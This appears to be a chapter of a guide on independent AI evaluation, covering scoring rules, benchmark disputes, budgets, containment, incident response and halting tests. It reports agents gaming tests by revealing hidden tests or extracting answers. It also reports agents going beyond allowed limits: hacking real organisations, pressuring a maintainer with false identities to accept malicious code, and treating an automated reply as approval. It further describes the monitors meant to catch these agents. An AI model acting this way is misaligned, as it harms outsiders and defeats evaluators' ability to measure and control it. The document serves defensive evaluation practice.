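The plan should specify how the evaluator will handle runs in which a server fails, the task proves impossible, the model refuses or the model cheats. The evaluator may repeat a run after a server failure if it keeps the original transcript. It should remove an impossible task from every model's results, including those of models that were scored as solving it. Refusals should be listed separately in the report.

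The plan should define cheating, but agents will find methods that the definition doesn't cover, so it should also name the person who will rule on these cases. That person should decide from the transcript alone, without knowing how the ruling affects the total score.

### A record of every version tested

The evaluator should list every checkpoint, harness and setting it tried, including those it abandoned. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows why readers need this record. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said the higher figure came from a reasoning setting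 that customers could not buy.

OpenAI said that results vary by a few points with the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, which supports this explanation. But readers could not tell a correction from a search for a better number. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that companies should report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

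A plan for a fictional evaluation might combine the safeguards like this:

> We gave this plan to our reviewer on 3 March. We will test whether the agent can take over a simulated company network. We drew 20 of our 60 tasks at random as a holdout set. The developer has seen the other 40 but none of the solutions. We will adjust the harness on ten separate practice tasks, freeze it on 10 March and then run each of the 60 tasks five times on the final checkpoint. We will count cheating as failure, but we will also report the result with cheating counted as success and the result with those runs dropped. We will repeat a run only if our own server fails, and will keep the original transcript. A second reader, who will not see the running total, will rule on cases this plan does not cover. Our report will list every checkpoint, harness and setting we tried.

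### FrontierMath: the developer owned the questions

FrontierMath consists of original, unpublished mathematics problems, so that they can't have been in models' training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced the benchmark in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

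Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for o3's launch. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many did not know. Epoch AI explained OpenAI's ownership and access even later, after a contractor had complained online.

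Epoch AI acknowledged in its reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. A developer could keep that promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said in a comment quoted by The Decoder that he believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

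Epoch AI put 50 problems in that set, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly from the outset. It withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, a later and harder set.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once in two runs, including five from the holdout set, which OpenAI could not see. The model solved 25% of the holdout problems and 11% of the problems OpenAI could see. One would expect the reverse if OpenAI's access had inflated the score, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

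OpenAI and Epoch AI made the deciding choice in their contract, when they agreed who would own and see the problems. We can't tell from those terms whether o3's 25% score was inflated. If Epoch AI had kept the solutions and run o3 itself, the score might have been the same or lower, but readers would have had an independent result on the day of the announcement.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can check the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. An evaluator with a private test should pay outside experts to check the answers before testing any models.

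### Chatbot Arena: the provider chose which version to release

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. The site ranks chatbots, but a developer could select among versions of an agent in the same way.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten. A company could see how its variants scored and release only the best.

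Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result because each score is partly luck. If 27 identical copies of a model each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

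The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. Arena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving and dilute the lucky ones. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less after that. It also pointed out that the size of the effect in the researchers' simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. The paper also reports the simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

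The two sides also disagree about disclosure. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. Arena says that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the system could handle. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Arena was defending its own site and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it. Arena first responded publicly that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the paper's main point.

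Under Arena's rules, the company chose which variant to publish, and readers could not see how many it had tried. Arena could have removed the luck that helped the chosen variant win by calculating the published score only from votes cast after the company had made its choice. Arena estimates that this would change the score only slightly, but the Aya experiment suggests that even 17 points can move a model past several rivals.

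Arena has since adopted part of this remedy. Under the September 2025 policy of LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, a model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The policy also states that every company may test several variants, and it still lets companies keep the scores of unreleased variants private. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time.

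### ARC-AGI-3: two harnesses for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize originally used the same plain harness for every model because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers around it. It had good evidence for this policy. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, with a custom harness built by hand, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

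A plain harness can also handicap a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised ARC Prize's harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and deleting the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted settings that were available to all customers and not designed for the benchmark, but warned that models might no longer compete on equal terms if each company used different settings.

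When OpenAI released Astra that September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness retained its hidden reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
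| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning effort. The model scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models and the Provider Adapter score to measure how well a model performs with its developer's own features. It now publishes both scores with labels.

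OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score for Astra. It compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and mentioned Astra's harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison.

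OpenAI also reports each model's best score across reasoning-effort settings. A draft of the post it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published post gave 99.9%, which matches the result at high effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small difference between the two scores could easily be luck.

ARC Prize decided which harnesses to run, and OpenAI decided which score to advertise. Both disclosed their choices, though OpenAI did so much less prominently. Giving someone else control of the launch post would have changed only how the scores were interpreted, since both are genuine. The division of roles was valuable because ARC Prize ran the tests itself. If OpenAI alone had run them, the public might never have seen the 62.7% score.

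Published rules also help outsiders notice exceptions. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but even the cheapest Astra run in its results cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize should state in the policy when it may exceed the cap.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three ways to score cheating

METR normally counts cheating as failure when it estimates a model's time horizon. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

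METR calculated the time horizon at 50% reliability under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success gives the model credit for skills it never showed. Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

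METR chose the scoring rule and kept to its usual one. It disclosed all three values in a post that OpenAI had to approve, and said that none was a robust measurement. If OpenAI had chosen the rule and published only one value, the same transcripts could have produced a result more than 20 times as high. Once all three values are public, the choice of headline value affects only how readers interpret the results.

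Changing who looked for the cheating could have changed the result. However carefully METR had written the rule, a reviewer who missed some of the cheating would have counted those runs as successes and raised the 11.3-hour estimate. METR also believes that the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the plan should set both the wording and the penalty before the runs.

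METR still concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. Because its own measurement had failed, it had to rely on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared. An evaluator could prepare for such a failure by naming a second, independent test in the plan and reserving enough time to run it.

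## Setting resource limits and containing the agent

Before an AI agent starts work, the operator sets two kinds of limits. Measurement limits cap the agent's tokens, time, money and attempts, so they affect its score. Safety limits protect people who aren't involved in the test by restricting which networks the agent can reach, which accounts it can use, what it can buy and which systems it may attack.

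A single setting can both limit an agent's resources and contain it. Internet access, for example, may help an agent finish a hacking task, but it also lets the agent reach people outside the evaluation. A wrong resource limit is easier to fix than a failed safety limit. If a token cap turns out to be wrong, the evaluator can correct the score or repeat the run, but neither helps a company whose database the agent opened because a network control failed. An evaluator may therefore raise a token cap partway through an evaluation if it records the change, but nobody should loosen a safety limit while the agent is running.

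The table suggests who should set, enforce and verify each limit.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who enforces it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and money per attempt | Evaluator, in the test plan | Operator, through the harness | Reviewer, against the developer's usage records |
| Time per attempt | Evaluator, in the test plan | Operator | Reviewer, from the times in the transcripts |
| Number of attempts | Evaluator, in the test plan | Operator | Reviewer, by counting transcripts |
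| Network access | Evaluator, on the operator's advice | Operator, with controls outside the agent's machine | Someone who did not build the environment |
| Accounts and passwords | Whoever owns the accounts | The owner, who can cancel them | Someone who did not build the environment |
| Purchases by the agent | Evaluator, with none as the default | Operator, by giving the agent no means of payment | Someone who did not build the environment |
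| Permitted targets | Evaluator, with the consent of any real owner | Operator, through the network controls | Someone who did not build the environment |

A reviewer can verify the measurement limits from the records after the runs, but someone has to verify the safety limits before the first run, when the evaluator is usually in a hurry to start.

### How a budget changes a score

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 60 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of $100 per attempt. The worst-case bill is 60 × 5 × $100, or $30,000. An agent that is failing a task will often keep spending until it reaches the cap, so a weak agent can cost more to test than a strong one. The funder should therefore have the whole sum available.

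If the evaluator has only $12,000, it might lower the cap to $40 per attempt. Suppose that without any cap the agent would succeed in 150 of the 300 attempts. Sixty of those successes would cost less than $40 each, another 60 between $40 and $100, and the last 30 more than $100. The agent would then score 50% with no cap, 40% with the $100 cap, and 20% with the $40 cap, which would stop 90 attempts that could have succeeded.

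The evaluator could instead keep the $100 cap and make two attempts at each task, which also costs at most $12,000. It should then expect a score near 40%, but it would learn less about how reliably the agent solves each task. This is the better choice when the evaluator wants to measure the agent's best performance.

The operator can also check cheaply whether the $40 cap is too low by saving the state of every run that reaches it and later continuing a few of them. If the 60 successes below the cap cost $25 each on average, they and the 240 capped attempts cost $11,100 together. The remaining $900 is enough to continue 15 of the capped runs, chosen at random, from $40 to $100. A quarter of the capped runs would succeed in that range, so the chance that none of the 15 succeeds is about 1%.

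Token limits have a large effect on results in real tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that agents solved around 8% of the tasks in one of its cyber suites only when allowed at least 10 million tokens. Low limits cut off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person one minute requires thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

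The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. An evaluator that keeps the same cap year after year may therefore underestimate the rate of progress.

Dangerous tasks can be cheap for a serious attacker. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network, Zero Energy, the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra needed $429. With a $100 cap, at least half of the newer model's successful runs would have failed, and a reader might have concluded that the network was safe from it.

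Spending more does not always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is adequate when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a metric should account for spending when the returns are high. An evaluator can tell which case applies only by trying more than one budget.

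Small evaluators may not have the resources to do that for every task. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute advises them to start from the decision the results will inform and use a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. This is sensible as long as the evaluator doesn't treat an agent's failure on the light test as reassurance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether using a lower-compute version of a test is good practice.

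### The FrontierMath Erdős budget

Epoch AI's runs on a set of mathematics problems illustrate both a fixed budget and a faulty meter. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026. The agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof. Every model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a cap of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, so testing one model costs at most 68 × $300, or $20,400.

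Under these limits, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets and some with a different harness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five across all attempts, which together cost more than $220,000 in computing.

The solutions to the three additional conjectures cost $363, $405, $617 and $1,384, so the $300 cap would have ruled out all of them. There are four costs because the agent solved one conjecture twice. Luck also mattered, since Astra solved two of the three conjectures in only one of three attempts each. Epoch AI made 172 attempts with larger budgets at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded.

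Epoch AI keeps 3% as Astra's official score because the other attempts had unequal budgets. That score is the right one for comparing models but a poor guide to what AI can do with more money or another method, especially since an agent may find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

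Epoch AI's harness enforced the $300 cap using the wrong prices. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Epoch AI disclosed the mistake, recalculated the costs and withdrew credit for a third solution that had cost $405.

It could not correct the budget figure the agent had been given. When the agent had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining, and the agent might have worked differently with the right figure. Adamczewski and Bloom give the cost of the run as "roughly $20,000", but this appears to be the planned budget, since the 65 attempts that reached the cap must have cost at least $35,000 in all.

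An evaluator can prevent this by asking the developer for a price before testing, then comparing the meter with the developer's usage records after the first few attempts. If the developer won't provide a price, the evaluator can avoid the problem by capping tokens instead. Epoch AI does this for its separate set of open problems, allowing each model four attempts of up to a million output tokens each (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). A token cap has its own bias, because a model that costs ten times as much per token gets ten times as much money. The evaluator should choose the cap that fits its question and report both tokens and dollars.

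Epoch AI also gave its Erdős agents no network access and ran the proof checker in a separate environment that they could not alter. Instead of the internet, the agents had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. This library had made no difference to the results on an earlier set of conjectures, so the containment probably reduced accuracy very little. Hacking tests are harder to contain in this way because real attackers download tools and look things up as they work.

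### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* give enough detail to compare who held each duty.

| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the environment | Irregular, a contractor | AISI |
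| Was the agent meant to have internet access? | No, but it did | Yes |
| Who checked the network boundary | Neither company found the opening | AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reassess it in time |
| Who was watching | Apparently nobody in real time | AISI's security team, with general monitoring |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |
| Time from the first known action to discovery | About three months | About three days |
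| Who told those affected | Anthropic | AISI, partly through GitHub |

#### Anthropic and Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

All six runs involved environments from Irregular, which builds and helps to run security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model did have access, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and Anthropic says that neither company knew. Each seems to have assumed that the other had made sure there was no access.

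Anthropic lists several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs as the agents worked, and reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Both companies were able to do at least some of this. When two organisations can both perform a check, the contract has to name one of them, because otherwise each can reasonably expect the other to do it. This applies to small checks too. In one test, a quick search would have revealed that the fictional company Irregular had chosen as the target shared its name with a real website.

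Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July, the day its review began. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, and it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

Three days is a short delay for a company that has just discovered such a problem, but Irregular had other customers. OpenAI has disclosed a similar incident in one of Irregular's tests, and Irregular later traced the incidents its customers publicly disclosed to a single issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Anyone still using that scenario over the weekend would have run the same risk without knowing it. A contract should require whichever party first suspects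 a breach to tell the other the same day, and require the builder to warn every other customer with the same configuration.

The SC Media column asks whether an evaluator that discovers a fault months later could tell a customer which runs it affected. The evaluator can do this only if it has recorded the configuration of every run. Otherwise, one mistake casts doubt on all the evaluator's work for every customer.

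Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a good attitude for a company making repairs, and it avoids a public argument with a contractor. But it does not settle who should have tested the boundary, and the next contract has to specify who does.

#### Was it the model or the people?

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its best argument is that the models were given a false description of their situation. They were told to attack a target and assured that they could not reach any real system, so it was a natural mistake to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

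That explains some of the behaviour better than the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned itself back into believing that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but rightly declines to draw a firm conclusion from three cases.

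Whether a model would stop on recognising a real target matters less for dividing the duties than it might seem. Evaluators test a model before release because nobody yet knows how it will behave, so they can't rely on its judgement as a safety limit. Even a model that always stops when it recognises a real target will already have reached that target.

#### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's incident had a different cause. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, in a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project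 to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. They later contacted GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached.

AISI detected its incident far sooner than Anthropic did, largely because somebody was monitoring the network. But that monitoring covered AISI's systems in general. Nobody had built monitoring for this evaluation, and the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI also relied partly on luck, since in several cases only the caution of a member of the public prevented a worse outcome.

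The failure lay in the decision to open the internet connection. A technical test of the boundary would not have caught it, because the connection was open on purpose. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, less capable models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also found that some task instructions were misconfigured, which led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Someone should have confirmed that the task could be solved inside the boundary. The misconfigured instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way with correct ones.

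AISI's ten runs in 122 and Anthropic's six in 141,006 are not comparable. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into a real system, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Every AISI agent also had an open connection, whereas most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have none.

The figures within AISI's tests are more informative. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so it may have influenced several others. The open connection therefore also damaged the measurement, because repeated attempts at a task need to start from the same position.

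### Why an instruction is not a boundary

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope. AISI had not specifically prohibited using the open internet in this way, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Clear instructions take very little effort to write, and every test should include them. They should also be accurate, because a model told that it has no internet access may dismiss signs that its target is real.

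AISI later tested how well instructions restrain an agent, using a simulation that could not affect live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. AISI saw signs that Astra sometimes recognised the simulation, so it may behave differently on the real internet. Even so, a rule that an agent occasionally breaks is not enough to protect outsiders over hundreds of runs.

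Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval even though nobody had approved anything. If no person is available to answer such a request, the harness should refuse it by default and alert whoever is on duty.

### A check before the run

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and has since resumed most of its evaluations with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access each time. In October, three US government agencies published similar voluntary practices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend restricting agents to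 approved network addresses, having people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, starting only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and having outside auditors assess the controls.

A private programme can combine these lessons in a check with three steps, each assigned to a different person.

1. **The operator declares the boundary.** It lists every system, account and outside service the agent will be able to reach, with a reason for each. The declaration includes the exact instructions the agent will receive, the names of all fictional targets, any safeguards that are off, and the person who will watch the run.
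2. **A second party tests it.** Someone who did not build the environment tries it from the agent's position, with the agent's own accounts. She confirms that everything on the list works and that nothing else is within reach. She searches for real organisations with the same names as the targets, checks that the task has a solution inside the boundary, and sets off a false alarm to see whether the person on duty responds.
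3. **A named person authorises the start.** He reads the declaration and the test results, decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and signs for one model, one version of the environment and a fixed period. If any of these changes, the approval lapses.

The first two steps would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the instructions said there was no internet access and a tester would have found a connection. AISI knew about its connection, so it also needed the third step, with an approval that expired when a more capable model arrived.

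The second party has to test the finished environment, not just review its design. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error nonetheless gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Nobody has reported harm to outsiders, but the error made the network easier to attack and so affected what the test measured.

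Who should be the second party depends on who built the environment. If a contractor built it, the evaluator or developer that will use it can run the boundary test. If the evaluator built it, the developer's security staff are a reasonable choice, because they know what the model can do and the test gives them no influence over the scores. They should not see the task solutions during the test.

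The authoriser should not be the person with the most to lose from a late start. In a five-person team, that may be the lead, who has promised the developer a report by a certain date. If nobody else is senior enough, the lead can sign, but only after the engineer who tested the boundary has passed it in writing. The lead should not be able to overrule a failed test.

The main objection to these restrictions is that they make tests less realistic. A real attacker has the internet, so an agent without it may look less capable than it is. Evaluators can recover some realism by supplying approved copies of tools and documents, as Epoch AI did with its mathematics papers, or by simulating the outside world. If they still need a live connection, they can limit it to named services. The report should state what the agent could not reach, so that readers don't mistake a failure under containment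 for a lack of ability.

Most of the work doesn't require access to the new model, which addresses the other objection, that an evaluator with four business days can't spend two of them checking a network. The evaluator can build the environment and complete the first two steps beforehand, using a public model as a stand-in. Once the developer grants access, the second party only has to repeat the tests that a change of model could affect, such as whether the new accounts give access to anything they shouldn't.

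## Stopping a run and withdrawing access

Even a well-contained test sometimes has to stop early. *Aborting a run* stops one attempt at a task. *Suspending a programme* halts every test of a certain kind until somebody restarts them. *Revoking credentials* cancels the accounts or keys the evaluator uses to access the model. *Ending the engagement* terminates the contract. The table lists a suggested holder for each power.

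| Act | Who may do it | How fast | What to record | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort one run | Operator, evaluator, developer or an automatic monitor | Seconds | The trigger, the time and the transcript up to that point | Evaluator, after a second person has checked the cause |
| Suspend a programme | Evaluator or developer | The same day | The reason, the tests affected and the conditions for restarting | Evaluator and developer together, after someone else has tested the fix |
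| Revoke credentials | Whichever of the two learns of the problem first | Minutes | Which credentials, who held them, and any use nobody can explain | Developer, by issuing new ones once the evaluator has closed the leak |
| End the engagement | Evaluator or developer | Weeks, except after a serious breach | The grounds, the evidence for them and the work left unfinished | Both, by a new agreement, or an arbitrator |

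Whoever stops the work should take the smallest step that removes the danger. If an agent attacks the wrong computer because of an error in one task's instructions, the operator can abort that run. If every run shares the same faulty network, somebody has to suspend the programme. A leaked key only needs replacing, so a developer that ends a whole engagement over one has gone well beyond what safety requires, and outsiders can reasonably suspect another motive.

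### Aborting a run

An agent can do damage faster than a person watching it can read its commands. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic monitor the company built after its agents reached real organisations during hacking tests. The monitor looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it detects this behaviour, it blocks the command before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

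False alarms from a monitor like this can also distort the results. Suppose it flags one in 10,000 harmless actions. An agent that takes 500 actions has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, but one that takes 5,000 has about a 39% chance. The monitor would end many of the longest tasks, and the agent would look worse at long tasks than it is. The operator can limit this by saving the state of each aborted run, so the run can continue if a second person finds the alarm was false.

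If the alarm was genuine, the report should include the aborted run as a finding. The developer may also need to abort runs, but the evaluator should decide how those runs count, as with any other disputed run.

### Anthropic's halt of cyber evaluations

Anthropic was right to suspend all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, because it did not yet know how many test environments had an unintended internet connection. It also stopped its own tests, so it is hard to see the halt as a way of silencing outsiders.

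The internal pause was brief. Outside evaluators resumed testing unreleased models later. Anthropic announced this on 31 August without saying when they had resumed, so the public knows when the external pause began but not its exact end date. Reuters reported that it lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic's post uses that phrase only for a separate pause in training.

Before restarting, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Several resemble the boundary check that AISI's and Anthropic's incidents suggest. Others are less obvious:

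- The evaluator should have the model under test try to break out of the environment, without internet access and under close supervision. The model should have orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Keys for using the model should stay outside the environment, where the agent can't take them.
- Prompts should give the model instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.
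- A monitor that knows the scope of the test should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes beyond it.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. This helps protect evaluators, because a developer that must meet its own conditions has less reason to set burdensome ones.

Anthropic called the halt, wrote the conditions and decided when to restart. A less scrupulous developer with the same powers could keep outside evaluators from testing a model until after its release, while continuing its own tests. Anthropic's halt to external testing lasted up to 39 days, longer than the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary for an evaluation. A contract could require a developer that releases a model during a halt to list in the system card the outside tests that were missed.

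Someone other than the developer should also test the fix before the restart. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review of the incidents with METR, and on 31 August it was still planning one. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes a September pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 but no such review. Anthropic was probably right not to wait for a full investigation, which would have kept outside evaluators away for months. A better condition for restarting would have been to have outsiders attack the new controls for a few days.

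### The key stolen from METR

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a developer's models. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held one of these keys. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written software silently switched the login off. An attacker found the exposed server and got the key by asking one of the agents for it. METR (2026) reports that the attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000.

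METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. It often uses huge numbers of tokens, and its tests of unreleased models produce so many spurious errors that staff had become used to them. The developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to query, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

As soon as METR recognised the problem, it cancelled the key and revoked all of the researcher's access. It also copied the server and the researcher's laptop for investigators, then shut down the server, replaced every credential stored on it, and wiped the laptop. METR kept the developer informed, and an outside security company checked METR's findings and made its own assessment.

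The delay in detecting the theft mattered far more than the speed of the revocation. Losses averaged nearly $29,000 a day, so an alert on the first day would have prevented most of them. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. The developer is better placed to prevent the next case, because it sees every request and could offer a hard limit. An evaluator could help by telling the developer in advance when large tests will run, so that unexplained use stands out.

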